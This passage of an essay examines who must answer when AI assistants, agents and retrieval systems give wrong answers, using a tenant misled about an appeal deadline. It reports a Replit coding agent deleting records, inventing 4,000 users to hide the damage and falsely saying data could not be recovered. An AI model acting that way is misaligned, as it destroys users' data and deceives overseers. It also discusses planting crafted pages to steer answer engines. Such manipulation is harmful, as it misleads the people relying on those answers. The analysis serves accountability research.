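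Their remedy is the liability firebreak, a point set in advance by contract at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user against other agents' failures, or stop and ask the human at the start of the chain for fresh authority. They would apply firebreaks more strictly to actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a database. In the tenant's case, the assistant might reach a firebreak before passing a question about a legal deadline to another firm's agent. Either the contractor would accept full liability for the other agent's answer, or the assistant would stop and ask the council.

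An agent that has nothing to lose can't really assume liability, so some person or firm behind it has to. Once that is settled, assuming liability makes clear who will pay, but the tenant still doesn't know why anyone thought the second agent was fit to advise her. Similarly, a driver with good insurance still has to speak to the person he hit. Stopping helps her more, because someone at the council then has to decide whether to go ahead, and she can ask that person for reasons. However, Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for approval start to accept them without thinking.

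Between firebreaks, they propose checking work link by link. If A gives a task to B and B gives part of it to C, then B checks C's work, and A checks both B's own work and whether B checked C's. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims from B and B claims from C, so nobody can escape by blaming a subcontractor. This is close to the debtor argument, except that every claim in the scheme belongs to a party to one of the contracts. The tenant signed none of them, so her claim on the council has to come from what the council owed her.

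### Losing the trace and losing the duty

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure whether anyone can still trace an action to its source. For each relevant action, an investigator works back from whatever carried it out towards the person who began the process. Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which the record preserves the whole chain. Attribution chain depth is how far, on average, an investigator can follow the chain before reaching a break. In one example, a log shows that agent B called an outside service that returned sensitive data, but not that agent A had given B the task.

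Small losses add up quickly. Suppose a chain has ten handoffs and the system records each one with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that the full chain survives is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Attribution completeness would therefore be about 60 per cent, although each link looks reliable. An investigator working back from the end would trace about 7.6 of the ten handoffs on average. With 20 handoffs, the full chain would be intact only about 36 per cent of the time. For a ten-link chain to be intact 95 per cent of the time, the system would have to record each handoff with a probability of about 0.995.

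Real losses are unlikely to be independent. One badly configured server may lose the records of every handoff or of none. If the ten records always survived or vanished together, the full chain would survive 95 per cent of the time. If no two were ever missing from the same chain, it would survive only 50 per cent of the time. The 60 per cent figure therefore illustrates how losses build up and shouldn't be used as a forecast for any particular system.

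Better logging is feasible. Nian and colleagues describe a software layer that checks and signs a record of each action before it happens, adding a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It reliably captures which agent acted but not the whole chain of delegation behind the action, which is the record long chains most need. The researchers also report a method for when the logs are gone. Each agent's text carries a hidden statistical pattern, which an investigator with the right key can look for afterwards. In tests with four to six agents, the method matched 82 to 87 per cent of the text to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed all the agents' identifiers, it matched only 22 to 24 per cent, though the alternatives reached at most 4 per cent. Even when the method works, it shows which agent wrote each passage but does not show who assigned the task.

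Nian and colleagues conclude that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable, meaning that an auditor can work out whether the system broke a rule and who was responsible. In that sense the conclusion is hard to dispute, but it doesn't follow that a missing record removes anyone's duty to answer. If a firm passes on the wrong deadline on Monday and the handoff record disappears on Friday, the firm has still passed it on. In the research project *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design*, van Hees likewise assumes that in cases of many hands, certain people are already responsible but others can't easily identify them, because evidence is missing or costs too much to gather. The task is then to design a procedure that brings out the truth.

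Losing the record of how an error spread changes what the duty to answer can achieve. An engineer at the fourth firm may never learn that her stored copy misled anyone, so she can hardly be criticised for not writing to the tenant. But if an investigator later finds the link and the tenant asks her about it, she can't reply that it is too late to ask.

The tenant also starts at the other end of the chain, with the council, because she knows whose website she used. An investigator who works back from the program that produced the error reaches the council last, and one missing record can hide the council's role. The tenant needs the log to find the firms in the middle, but she can question the council without it. If the council can't say what happened between its website and the wrong number, she can ask why it gave the task to a chain that nobody could trace.

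## Errors that enter through retrieved sources

The tenant's wrong deadline traces back to a web page, and the assistant may have given her a link to it. A reference in a newspaper article or textbook usually leads to someone who can defend the claim. But when software looks up documents and then writes a reply, the reference may lead to someone who never made the claim, so who has to explain a mistake depends on what went wrong between the document and the reply.

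### How a retrieval system answers

Before anyone can ask a question, somebody has to choose a collection of documents, such as all the pages on the council's website. Software copies them, cuts them into short passages and usually turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that roughly represents what the passage is about. The index stores the vectors with the text. When the tenant asks how long she has to appeal, the software turns her question into a vector too and compares it with the stored ones. A common measure of how close a question $q$ is to a passage $p$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

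$$\text{score}(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

The score approaches 1 as the directions of the two vectors converge. The system gives the few highest-scoring passages to a language model, along with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages. The model writes a reply, and the system adds citations pointing to the passages.

The retrieval score doesn't measure whether a passage is true or up to date. Suppose the old page reads "You have 60 days to appeal against a housing decision" and scores 0.91, while the current page reads "Your request must reach us within 28 days of the date on your letter" and scores 0.86. If the system passes on only the highest-scoring passage, the model never receives the 28-day deadline. Walton calls the score a proxy for fit, and it can be high even when the fit is poor.

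### Four kinds of error

In the tenant's case, the source was wrong and the assistant repeated it accurately. The officer can explain why the page stayed up, the contractor why the index didn't favour newer pages, and the council why it let an assistant give legal advice from pages nobody had reviewed.

A source can also be correct when it is written but out of date when a system uses it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, gives an example. Microsoft's Copilot said that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006. Microsoft owes an explanation because its product presented the trial as current, but the BBC reporter doesn't, because the article made no claim about 2025. The only difference between the reporter and the council's officer is that the officer's job included keeping the page correct.

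Sometimes the source is right but the system misreports it. If the current page gave 28 days for appeals and 60 days for complaints, and the model mixed them up, the page's author would have nothing to justify. The author might even be owed an account. When a BBC tester asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, the AI search service Perplexity attributed a quotation to a city council spokesperson and cited a BBC article that didn't contain it. The EBU found that the words appeared to be made up. The city council and the BBC could both ask Perplexity why it had put their names to them. (Someone whom such an answer falsely accuses may also have a claim for defamation.)

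In other cases the system fails to retrieve the right source. A month after Portugal's May 2025 election, Copilot answered a question about who had won with the results from 2024. If a page with the current results was never in the collection, whoever chose the collection has to explain why. If the page was there but ranked too low, whoever set up and tested the retrieval step has to explain the error.

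Finally, someone may plant or shape a source to influence the answer. Suppose the council lets its assistant search outside advice sites, and a firm that works for landlords publishes a page that gives the deadline as 60 days and is worded to match the questions tenants ask. Research that Walton cites suggests that a handful of crafted passages can determine a system's answer. The firm owes the tenant an explanation for publishing the false deadline and for disguising it. The council has to explain why it relied on pages anyone could write when it already had the correct deadline.

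A company can influence an AI assistant's answers openly and honestly. When the German broadcaster DW asked Google's Gemini what the chip maker Nvidia is famous for, half the sources came from Nvidia, and DW thought the reply read like a press release. Nvidia may praise its graphics cards on its own website, so Google has to explain why its assistant presented that praise as a neutral description.

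A person who repeats an answer may also owe an explanation. If the tenant tells a neighbour that the limit is 60 days and the neighbour misses his own deadline, she can say that she got the number from the council's website. That is a good excuse between neighbours. A housing adviser who told a client the same thing would have more to explain, because checking deadlines is her job.

| Error | Source's author | Party that chose the collection | System's operator | User who repeats the answer |
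|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source is wrong | Why it was wrong or still online, if others were entitled to rely on it | Why the collection included it | Why no check caught it | Why she trusted it, if others depend on her advice |
| The source is right but misreported | Nothing, and may be owed an account | Usually nothing | Why the reply departed from the source | Why she didn't open the source, if she could |
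| The right source is passed over | Nothing | Why the collection lacked it, if it did | Why the system ranked it too low | Little, since she couldn't see what was missing |
| Someone planted or shaped the source | Why they wrote it and hid their interest | Why outsiders could add to the collection | What it did to detect manipulation | Why she passed it on, though not what the source said |

The council and the contractor divide the two middle columns between them. If the persistence claim is right, then in every row the council also owes an explanation of its decision to delegate, even where the page's author and the neighbour have nothing to explain.

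### Provenance without backing

Walton's *The Captured Oracle* is mainly about planted and shaped sources. In its opening example, a voter asks an answer engine (a search system that writes its own replies) what a ballot measure would do. The engine gives her a fluent judgement with sources listed underneath. Someone with an interest in her vote planted one of those sources to shape the reply, and nothing on the screen shows this.

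Walton contrasts answer engines' replies with the excerpts that began to appear above ordinary search results around 2014. An excerpt repeated a sentence or two from a page and credited the page, so a reader who doubted it could find its publisher. An answer engine writes new text and attaches links. In Walton's terms, the links give the text provenance, because they show where the material came from, but not backing, because nobody has to stand behind the judgement the engine made from it.

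The distinction matters more for advice than for a deadline, which a single page can settle. Suppose the tenant asks whether she should appeal or request an internal review. The assistant recommends the review, citing one page about waiting times and another about fees. Both pages are correct and support the sentences they accompany. But nobody at the council has decided that tenants in her position should prefer a review, and neither page's author can defend the recommendation. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports a similar pattern in news, where chatbots can get facts right but fail on context and judgement.

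Walton holds that when a hidden author shapes an answer and a user acts on it, each owes a separate account. The user must answer for acting, but she is partly excused for accepting a slanted judgement because its author made it look impartial. The hidden author must answer for the slant and for the concealment, which makes his position worse. Exposing him lets people demand the account he owed from the start, but the user still owes hers. This fits the no-dilution claim well, since the user's excuse depends on what she could know, not on how many people were involved.

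Walton thinks the reader is wronged even when the answer is accurate. He compares this to forging a signature on a document whose contents are true, which falsely assures the reader that someone takes responsibility for it. The comparison is persuasive when a reader relies on that assurance, as the voter does when she takes a campaigner's view for an impartial summary. It is less persuasive for a question about how fish breathe, one of Walton's own examples, because few people want anyone to take responsibility for a correct reply. And the council's assistant gives no false assurance if the council accepts responsibility for what appears on its own site.

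Under Walton's proposed standard, a party may influence what an engine tells people if the resulting claim is true, the party discloses its interest, and someone named stands behind the claim and accepts the duty to answer for it. Walton has a commercial interest in this standard because his company sells services for influencing AI answers in ways the standard approves. He tells readers to weigh the argument accordingly, but adds that the standard is costly to meet. The distinction between provenance and backing holds regardless of who drew it, but the case for this standard needs support from someone who doesn't sell compliance with it.

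Walton admits that the standard also leaves a gap. Even if every source is true, disclosed and owned, the answer composed from them is a judgement that none of their authors made, and he leaves open whether it can have an author. But the council would still have to answer for choosing to publish composed recommendations, and Walton accepts that a platform is answerable for its design and for publishing such judgements.

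### Showing what retrieval passed over

A list of citations only helps a reader check the sources that the system used. In his later working paper *Building Answerable AI*, Walton argues that operators should also show the documents that retrieval passed over, which he calls the retrieval shadow. He thinks a named party can own the choice of which documents a system may search. But nobody wrote a rule ranking the old page above the current one for the tenant's wording. That ranking came from a learned representation of language, which engineers can test and adjust but can't own as they would a written standard. So he asks operators to make the ranking's effects visible enough for people to contest.

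If the assistant had shown the tenant that it also found a page that gave the figure as 28 days, she would probably have asked someone before day 40. But a system passes over nearly everything in its index each time it answers, so a complete list of what it passed over would be useless. A better list would contain the pages it nearly used that contradict the reply. Walton leaves for a later paper the question of what counts as adequate exposure.

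Even with a good list, the tenant would have to work out which of two official pages was current, even though it was the council's job to tell her the deadline. The contractor could have the assistant check the same list before replying and stop whenever two high-scoring passages give different numbers. The contractor can also answer for more than Walton's distinction suggests, because it chose how many passages the model receives and whether a page's date affects its rank.

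### Whether a cited answer is like a library

A defender of these systems could say that a cited answer works like a library or an index. A librarian who hands over an outdated law book doesn't vouch for what is in it. The reader can see the title and date, consult other books and decide what to believe. Nobody could run a library while answering for every sentence on its shelves, and people would get less help finding documents if librarians had to approve the contents first.

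This is a good defence of a list of links, and of an excerpt that quotes a page and names it. In *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures*, Ozturkcan (2026) criticises systems that present composed answers without prominently visible sources, but makes a similar exception for excerpts with prominent citations. The paper also holds the people and organisations that design, deploy and govern the platforms responsible for the effects.

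An answer composed from retrieved documents can contain a claim that appears in none of them. Perplexity found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the site, he had not. Similarly, a librarian who reads three books and then tells someone "you have 60 days" can't defend that statement by saying that she only lends books, because she has also given advice.

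The comparison also assumes that readers can check sources. When Radio France asked Gemini the question about Musk, the reply drew on a satirical radio segment but linked to a video from a British newspaper. It took another claim from a Wikipedia page it didn't link to, and that page credited "some media outlets" and referred to an article behind a paywall. A careful reader would have struggled to trace the answer to anyone who could defend it. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) quotes Luis Jiménez of Eurovision News, who complains that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles invisible to audiences.

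According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey found that 4 per cent of respondents in 27 markets always or often click from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19 per cent for search engines. This gap may exaggerate the difference in behaviour, because the figures include respondents who don't use chatbots for news, and only about 10 per cent use them for news each week.

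Low click rates alone don't refute the library defence, since an author who provides footnotes isn't to blame when people ignore them. What the operator invites people to do matters more. Because the council offered its assistant to save tenants from searching its pages, it can't fairly answer a complaint by saying the tenant should have searched them. The council also wrote the page in question, whereas libraries don't write most of their books.

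### How often citations and answers fail

In the EBU study, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions about the news in late May and early June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 replies for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorial comment and the separation of opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the replies and at least one problem of any size in 81 per cent.

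Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31 per cent of replies, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and context at 14 per cent. The sourcing figure includes replies that gave no sources, so a correct reply could still be counted. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its replies, compared with 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent for each of the other two. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 18 per cent. Among replies that contained direct quotations, 12 per cent had significant problems with the accuracy of those quotations.

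The wording of the questions may have made some of this worse. The broadcasters asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' content where possible, and Gemini often credited a broadcaster without linking to it. In the BBC's tests, the share of replies with a significant problem had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent in the six months before the study, and the companies have since released newer models. The results are therefore better evidence of the kinds of error that occur than of how often current assistants make them.

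A survey of more recent work, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), reports that Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims and classified about 11 per cent as insufficiently supported, though limits in how they retrieved and judged the sources affect the result. This figure isn't directly comparable with the EBU's, which counts whole replies. If unsupported claims occur independently, a reply with ten claims would have about a 69 per cent chance ($1 - 0.89^{10}$) of containing at least one. The chance would be lower if unsupported claims tend to occur together.

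Some pages cited by generative search engines may have no human writer. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four of these engines and ran the cited pages through an AI detector, which labelled about 16 per cent of 19,154 pages as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and a machine-written page can be accurate. The publisher of such a page can still answer for putting it online, but may have no writer who can give reasons for a particular sentence.

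Checking whether a citation supports a claim is a good way to find misreporting, but it won't reveal that a source has a commercial interest. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) proposes also testing whether an answer preserves a "material relationship". For the planted page, such a test might check whether the assistant told the tenant that the page came from a firm working for landlords. The paper's tests so far show only that its software follows its own rules, and the paper calls for human judgements before anyone claims that the method is accurate.

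### Whom audiences hold responsible

When an AI answer misreports a news story, the operator should have to explain the error, because the journalist's version was right. But BBC research summarised by the EBU found that people hold both AI providers and news brands responsible for errors they encounter. In the same research, 42 per cent of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, an online survey of 2,000 people in the UK, found that 63 per cent look to government and independent regulators to govern AI, yet people still hold media brands directly responsible.

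These surveys show where people are likely to take their complaints, but people can be wrong about who made a mistake, particularly when an answer names a broadcaster without showing how a model altered the broadcaster's story. A broadcaster that receives such a complaint can publish its original report but can't explain why the assistant changed it, so the reader still needs an explanation from the company that runs the assistant.

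## The people in the chain: who checks and who is blamed

A complaint can also reach the right organisation but stop at the wrong person inside it. Suppose the council responds to the tenant's case by having a housing adviser approve every reply about appeals before the assistant sends it. If another tenant gets a wrong deadline, the adviser's name will be on the approval. But she didn't choose the assistant, the pages it searches or the number of replies she has to approve in an hour. If the council leaves her to answer for the error, the tenant may learn how she missed it but not why the council relied on the assistant.

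### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Discussions of what an approver would need to make a difference usually use the term "meaningful human control". The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it expressed the demand that people, not algorithms, control decisions to use force. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven based it on guidance control, an idea from the theory of free will. According to this idea, a person controls what she does if it comes from a process of her own that responds to reasons.

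In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton describes two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts around it, and change its behaviour when those change. Under the tracing condition, its behaviour must trace back to at least one person who helped design it or uses it, and who understands what it does and what that means morally.

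The council wanted an assistant that gave tenants the current deadline. An assistant that tracked this reason would have stopped replying "60 days" once the limit became 28, so the council's assistant fails the first condition however many people approve its replies. The second condition requires somebody to know that the assistant could use an old page instead of the current one, and how this could harm a tenant. That person could be the adviser, but could also be a manager who never sees a reply, if she understood the system when she commissioned it.

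Having a person present doesn't by itself meet either condition. Ben Green argued in 2022 that people often can't effectively oversee the systems they are supposed to check, so rules requiring oversight give false assurance and can make a bad system look acceptable. He wanted institutions and democratic bodies to review such systems, rather than a lone approver. His criticism applies to an adviser who has 20 seconds for each reply.

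### The recruiter and the standard she inherited

Walton thinks that an approver can have full control over a decision and still leave something important undone. In his example, a firm trains a system on its past hiring records to predict which applicants will be a "high performer". The system returns a ranked shortlist, and a recruiter decides whom to advance. She can override the ranking, and the firm can identify who signed off on each decision. But she has never examined the records or asked what should count as high performance. She treats the ranking as evidence about the applicants, when it already includes a judgment about whom the firm should want.

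Both conditions seem to hold here, since the system follows the firm's stated reasons and people at the firm understand how it works. But the recruiter lacks what Walton calls authorship, meaning that someone has judged the standard behind a decision and can answer for it.

A defender of meaningful human control can reply that this case fails the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to relevant moral reasons, not just any reasons a firm has. If the firm's past managers favoured one kind of candidate, the definition of a high performer drawn from its records will reflect their bias. A system that predicts success by that definition isn't tracking the reasons it should, so the defender can reject it under the existing theory without appealing to authorship.

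Walton accepts this reading of the condition but denies it is enough. Tracking compares a system's behaviour with a set of reasons, and someone has to supply those reasons. Anyone who says the system uses a defective idea of merit is relying on a better one, and someone must answer for choosing it.

He supports this with two cases that distinguish control from authorship. In one, software sorts customers' support requests by how likely they are to escalate. Nobody disputes the definition of escalation and the staff understand the software, but the operator has never decided how good a prediction must be before she acts on it. In the other, from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a commander knowingly deploys an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict. They say both of their conditions are satisfied, although the attack is unlawful and the commander is culpable.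 Unlike the recruiter, the commander did make the necessary judgment, but he made it badly.

The commander's case is more convincing than the support desk example. An unlawful aim is surely a bad standard, yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not think it violates tracking, which directly damages the defender's reply. At the support desk, if everyone accepts the definition and the sorting works, it's hard to see what a customer is missing. An operator asked why a request waited could give a perfectly good explanation, even if she had to think of it on the spot.

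Walton would say that an explanation thought of on the spot isn't enough. He disagrees with Zeiser (2024), who also wrote about hiring software but asked only that decision-makers be in a position to endorse the value judgments behind a recommendation. The difference can matter to an applicant who asks why the firm turned her down. If the recruiter works out a defence of "high performer" after her complaint arrives, the defence may be sound, but it isn't the reason anyone rejected her.

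### What authorship asks of whom

Walton divides authorship into five judgments: what the system is for, what counts as a good output, how to check it, whether to act on it, and whether to stand behind the result. Someone far from the person who approves an output can make the first two judgments once, but the other three come up again with each decision. Walton therefore doesn't expect the approver to have settled everything about the output.

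Walton's example of success is a physician whose software drafts her consultation notes. The purpose is an accurate record, and the standards are those of her profession. She compares the draft with what happened in the room, corrects it, and signs it. She adopted the standards, though she didn't invent them, when she joined a profession that holds her to them. The recruiter's firm, by contrast, bought a product that happened to contain a definition of merit, and Walton denies that the firm adopted that definition by buying the product.

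The distinction is less sharp than it looks, because a firm whose directors spend ten minutes on the vendor's definition before signing has still faced the choice. Walton allows that people can author bad standards, so he would presumably have to count this as authorship, though poor authorship. His test therefore ensures that somebody has reasons to give, but not that they are good.

Walton calls the absence of this judgment an "answerability gap". The name is confusing because the vendor, the firm and the recruiter are all answerable already. A rejected applicant can ask the firm why it measured merit as it did. The honest answer may be "we never thought about it", which is a bad answer, and the firm can be criticised for it. Walton himself describes an abundance of people connected to the decision and a missing act of judgment. The firm still has a duty to answer, but it has very little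 to say because it never made that judgment.

This also suggests who should explain what. The recruiter can explain why she accepted a ranking, and the adviser why she approved a reply. Neither can explain the choice of target or of source pages unless she made it. A signature at the end of the process should therefore make the signer answerable only for the decision it records.

### Why checking wears thin

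Approval gets harder to take seriously as a system improves. Walton points out that it is reasonable to trust a system with a long record of success, but that the same record makes people feel less need to check in the one case where the system is wrong. He compares this with Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. A component had performed outside its tested limits on earlier flights and come back intact, and people took each safe return as confirmation that the limit was safe to cross.

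If the assistant gets one deadline in 500 wrong and the adviser takes two minutes to look up the current rule, she will find about one error for every 17 hours of checking. Her manager may well question that use of her time. If she stops checking, she is answerable for that, but so is whoever decided how many replies she had to approve and what would count as a good day's work.

AI agents, which take actions as well as write text, create another difficulty for approvers. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) discusses an entrepreneur who was building software with Replit's AI coding agent. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, made up 4,000 users to cover the damage, and wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the data. Huang argues that people authorise tasks, but permissions cover single operations, and the harm comes from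 many operations together. A log might show 47 approvals without showing what they led to.

Someone who approved all 47 steps can truthfully say that she never approved the result. That is a fair excuse, but it doesn't cover the earlier decision to give an agent access to important records. Someone makes a similar decision even when nobody approves the individual steps. For example, some coding agents have a setting that accepts whatever the agent proposes, which developers call "YOLO mode", and a user can be asked why she turned it on.

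### Moral crumple zones

In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe what can happen to a human operator when an automated system fails. The operator takes the blame although she had too little control over what happened, and the rest of the system comes through undamaged. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a collision so that the people inside survive.

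The recruiter doesn't quite fit, because she could have overridden any ranking. Walton nevertheless thinks she ends up in the same position, and he focuses on where the crumple zone lies. Car makers put it in a part that can be sacrificed. Similarly, he argues, blame for a decision whose standard nobody judged runs "downhill" to the person nearest the final act, who is often the most junior and easiest to replace. The firm appears to hold somebody to account by dismissing her, but it gives her successor the same ranking system.

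Walton describes the account itself as moving downhill, but it would be more accurate to say that the blame does. A firm that owes an applicant an account can't make its recruiter owe it instead without the applicant's agreement, just as a debtor can't transfer a debt without the creditor's. After the recruiter is dismissed, the applicant still doesn't know why the firm measured merit as it did, and the person best placed to describe how the rankings worked in practice no longer works there.

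Whether blame falls on the people lower in an organization is a question of fact, but Walton argues that it does from institutions' incentives rather than from a count of cases. A firm that fears bad publicity may prefer to dismiss an executive. In other firms nobody is dismissed, because everyone blames the software.

### Agency laundering

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) is about blaming the software. Just as a money launderer mixes illegal cash with the takings of a legitimate business so that nobody asks where it came from, an agency launderer mixes her own decision with a process that looks respectable so that people ask about the process instead of her.

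The first example is set in a university department and involves no computers. The chair wants to abolish a field called phlogiston studies and has the power to do it, but wants to avoid angering its supporters. So the chair fills a committee with people who also want the field abolished and puts it in charge of the curriculum. When the supporters complain, the chair tells them that the committee decided.

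On the chapter's definition, an agent launders its agency when:

1. it is morally responsible for some area of decision;
2. it gives another person, process or system a part in causing what happens there;
3. it presents that part as having a good quality, such as neutrality or reliability;
4. it thereby hides how far it caused the result itself; and
5. as a result it fails to give an adequate account of events for which it is responsible.

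The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. Suppose another chair also expects any committee to abolish the field, since it has little support in the department, but appoints one because departments should govern themselves. That chair has to explain only the appointment, and can do so. The first chair also has to explain having planned the outcome.

Rubel and colleagues apply the definition to Houston's school district, which used a system called EVAAS to decide which teachers to dismiss. EVAAS estimates each teacher's contribution from pupils' test scores. Its results are so interdependent that recalculating one teacher's score means recalculating them all, which is complex and very costly, so in practice nobody could audit the system. The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but that is different from measuring how much a teacher contributed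 to the progress. The American Statistical Association had said in 2014 that most studies found teachers to have only a marginal effect on such scores. Dismissed teachers were told that they were ineffective. According to the chapter, this was probably false in many cases, and it drew attention away from the district's decision to dismiss people based on EVAAS.

The district may have sincerely believed in its scores. The five conditions for "laundering" don't require a plot like the chair's, though the word suggests one, and the chapter applies it even to a company that was merely negligent. Some readers will find that harsh. Whether the district was sincere makes little difference to a dismissed teacher, because in either case she has asked about her dismissal and received an explanation of something else.

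The definition doesn't cover every use of software to steer people. The ride-hailing company Uber reminds drivers who are about to stop work that they are close to an earnings target. It uses psychology to keep them driving, but does so openly, and Rubel and colleagues don't count this as laundering. They do count Uber's forecasts of surge pricing, the higher fares that apply when passengers outnumber drivers. The forecasts draw in more drivers, which makes the higher fares less likely. Travis Kalanick, who then ran Uber, said the market set the price, although Uber had designed the scheme and sent the messages.

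An organisation can also launder a decision through a human approver. If the council tells tenants that a qualified adviser checks every reply, but not that she has 20 seconds for each one, it presents her check as reliable and hides its own part in the errors she misses. Sending a tenant the system's complete log can have the same effect, with technical detail in place of the adviser's qualifications.

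None of this proves that a delegator still owes an account. The first condition assumes that the delegator is responsible, so somebody who thinks delegation ends responsibility will deny that there is any responsibility to launder. The idea does explain how an organisation can have a duty without ever being pressed to meet it. The tenant, through no fault of her own, asks about the wrong thing, and the council answers the question she asked.

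### Blame and honesty when people delegate

Experiments suggest why delegators might find this attractive. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let one participant choose between a fair and an unfair division of money, or pass the choice to a second participant who also stood to gain from the unfair one. Those who lost out could pay to punish either of them. They mostly punished whoever had made the unfair choice, so the first participant could pass the choice on, profit from an unfair division, and escape much of the punishment.

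The second participant in that experiment was a person who chose freely. Software can't be punished in the same way, but delegating to it may make cheating feel less dishonest. Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that people behaved less honestly when they delegated a task to a machine. Participants earned money according to the die rolls that they, or a program acting for them, reported. Dishonesty was most common when they could give the program a general aim, such as earning more, without telling it to lie.

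This resembles the case of the department chair, who never told the committee what to decide. A delegator who says "I never told it to do that" may be telling the truth, but she can still explain what she did tell the system and what she expected to happen, so anyone harmed would do better to ask her about that.

### Identical drafts with different labels

Both experiments concern how people behave when they delegate a choice. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from Boston University and the consultancy BCG's research institute, examines how people behave when they check the result. Companies have started to describe AI agents as employees or teammates, and some list them on organisation charts. In a survey of 1,261 finance and human resources managers, 23 per cent said their organisation did so.

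About a week later, 857 of these managers took part in an experiment, and the analysis kept the 813 who passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with deliberate errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and the others reviewed job descriptions. A random third of the managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, another third that the drafts came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and the rest that they came from a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same across the three groups.

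The main measure of how well a manager checked was the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged passages that really were errors, with recall $R$, the share of the errors that the manager found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A manager who flags ten passages, six of which are among the 15 real errors, has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 score of 0.48. The average F1 score in the group that read about an AI tool was also 0.48.

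Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts:

| Outcome, among managers whose organisations list AI agents | AI tool | Change with AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for finding errors | 0.44 | Down 0.07 (16 per cent) |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 50 per cent | Up 22 points |
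| Share of accountability given to themselves | 51 per cent | Down 9 points |
| Share of accountability given to the AI system | 19 per cent | Up 8 points |

These managers were worse at finding errors and took less of the responsibility. Requests for another review are harder to interpret, because the experiment paid managers who asked after missing more than half the errors and penalised those who asked after catching most of them. A manager who knew she had done badly was therefore right to ask. But if everyone in an organisation checks less carefully and passes the work on for another check, the extra reviews may add little.

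Wiles and colleagues' explanation is that people examine a document more closely when they expect to have to justify approving it. They suggest that a manager sees a tool's draft as her own work, but feels she is only supervising when the draft comes from an employee. Asked whose fault an AI system's mistake would be, one manager they interviewed said "it's on the technology", just after explaining that nobody would penalise the technology for it.

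This result calls for caution. If 23 per cent of the 813 came from organisations with AI agents on their charts, the subgroup had fewer than 190 people, or around 60 for each label. The experiment assigned the labels at random but not the employers, so it can't show that putting an agent on a chart causes managers to check less. Firms that do this may differ in other ways, although industry, company size and use of AI didn't produce the same pattern. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers read that they had recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and it's reasonable to check a new tool's work more closely. But Alex had also been there for six months and managers did not check his drafts noticeably worse, which counts against this explanation.

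Across the whole sample, managers kept much the same share of accountability whether they worked with a program or a person. With the AI tool, they gave themselves 59 of the 100 points and gave the software 14. When the drafts came from a human employee, they gave themselves about 56, and most of the software's share went to their team instead. But software can't explain or regret anything, so a tenant who wanted the reasons behind its 14 points would have nobody to ask.

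### Where managers place the duty

Managers agree much less about who should answer when AI makes a serious mistake. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders. About a quarter named the employee using the system, about a quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team. Around 10 per cent named the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

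These answers only partly support the claim that blame passes down to junior employees. The employee was a popular choice, but roughly half of the respondents chose a manager or a specialist team. A survey about who should answer for an error also can't show whom companies actually discipline. A manager who thinks the risk team should answer may still let a junior employee take the blame.

There is similar confusion about who makes the decisions. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that only 34 per cent of top executives surveyed by the consultancy Pearl Meyer said it was consistently clear who makes decisions about AI, compared with 53 per cent of board members. In an earlier Pearl Meyer survey of 108 executives and directors, 90 per cent of board members said that leading on AI was a job for top executives and their direct reports, but the executives split four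 ways over who was accountable for AI strategy (Fortune, 2026). Setting a strategy is different from answering for an error, but an organisation that can't say who decided to use a system will have trouble finding anyone who knows why it was chosen.

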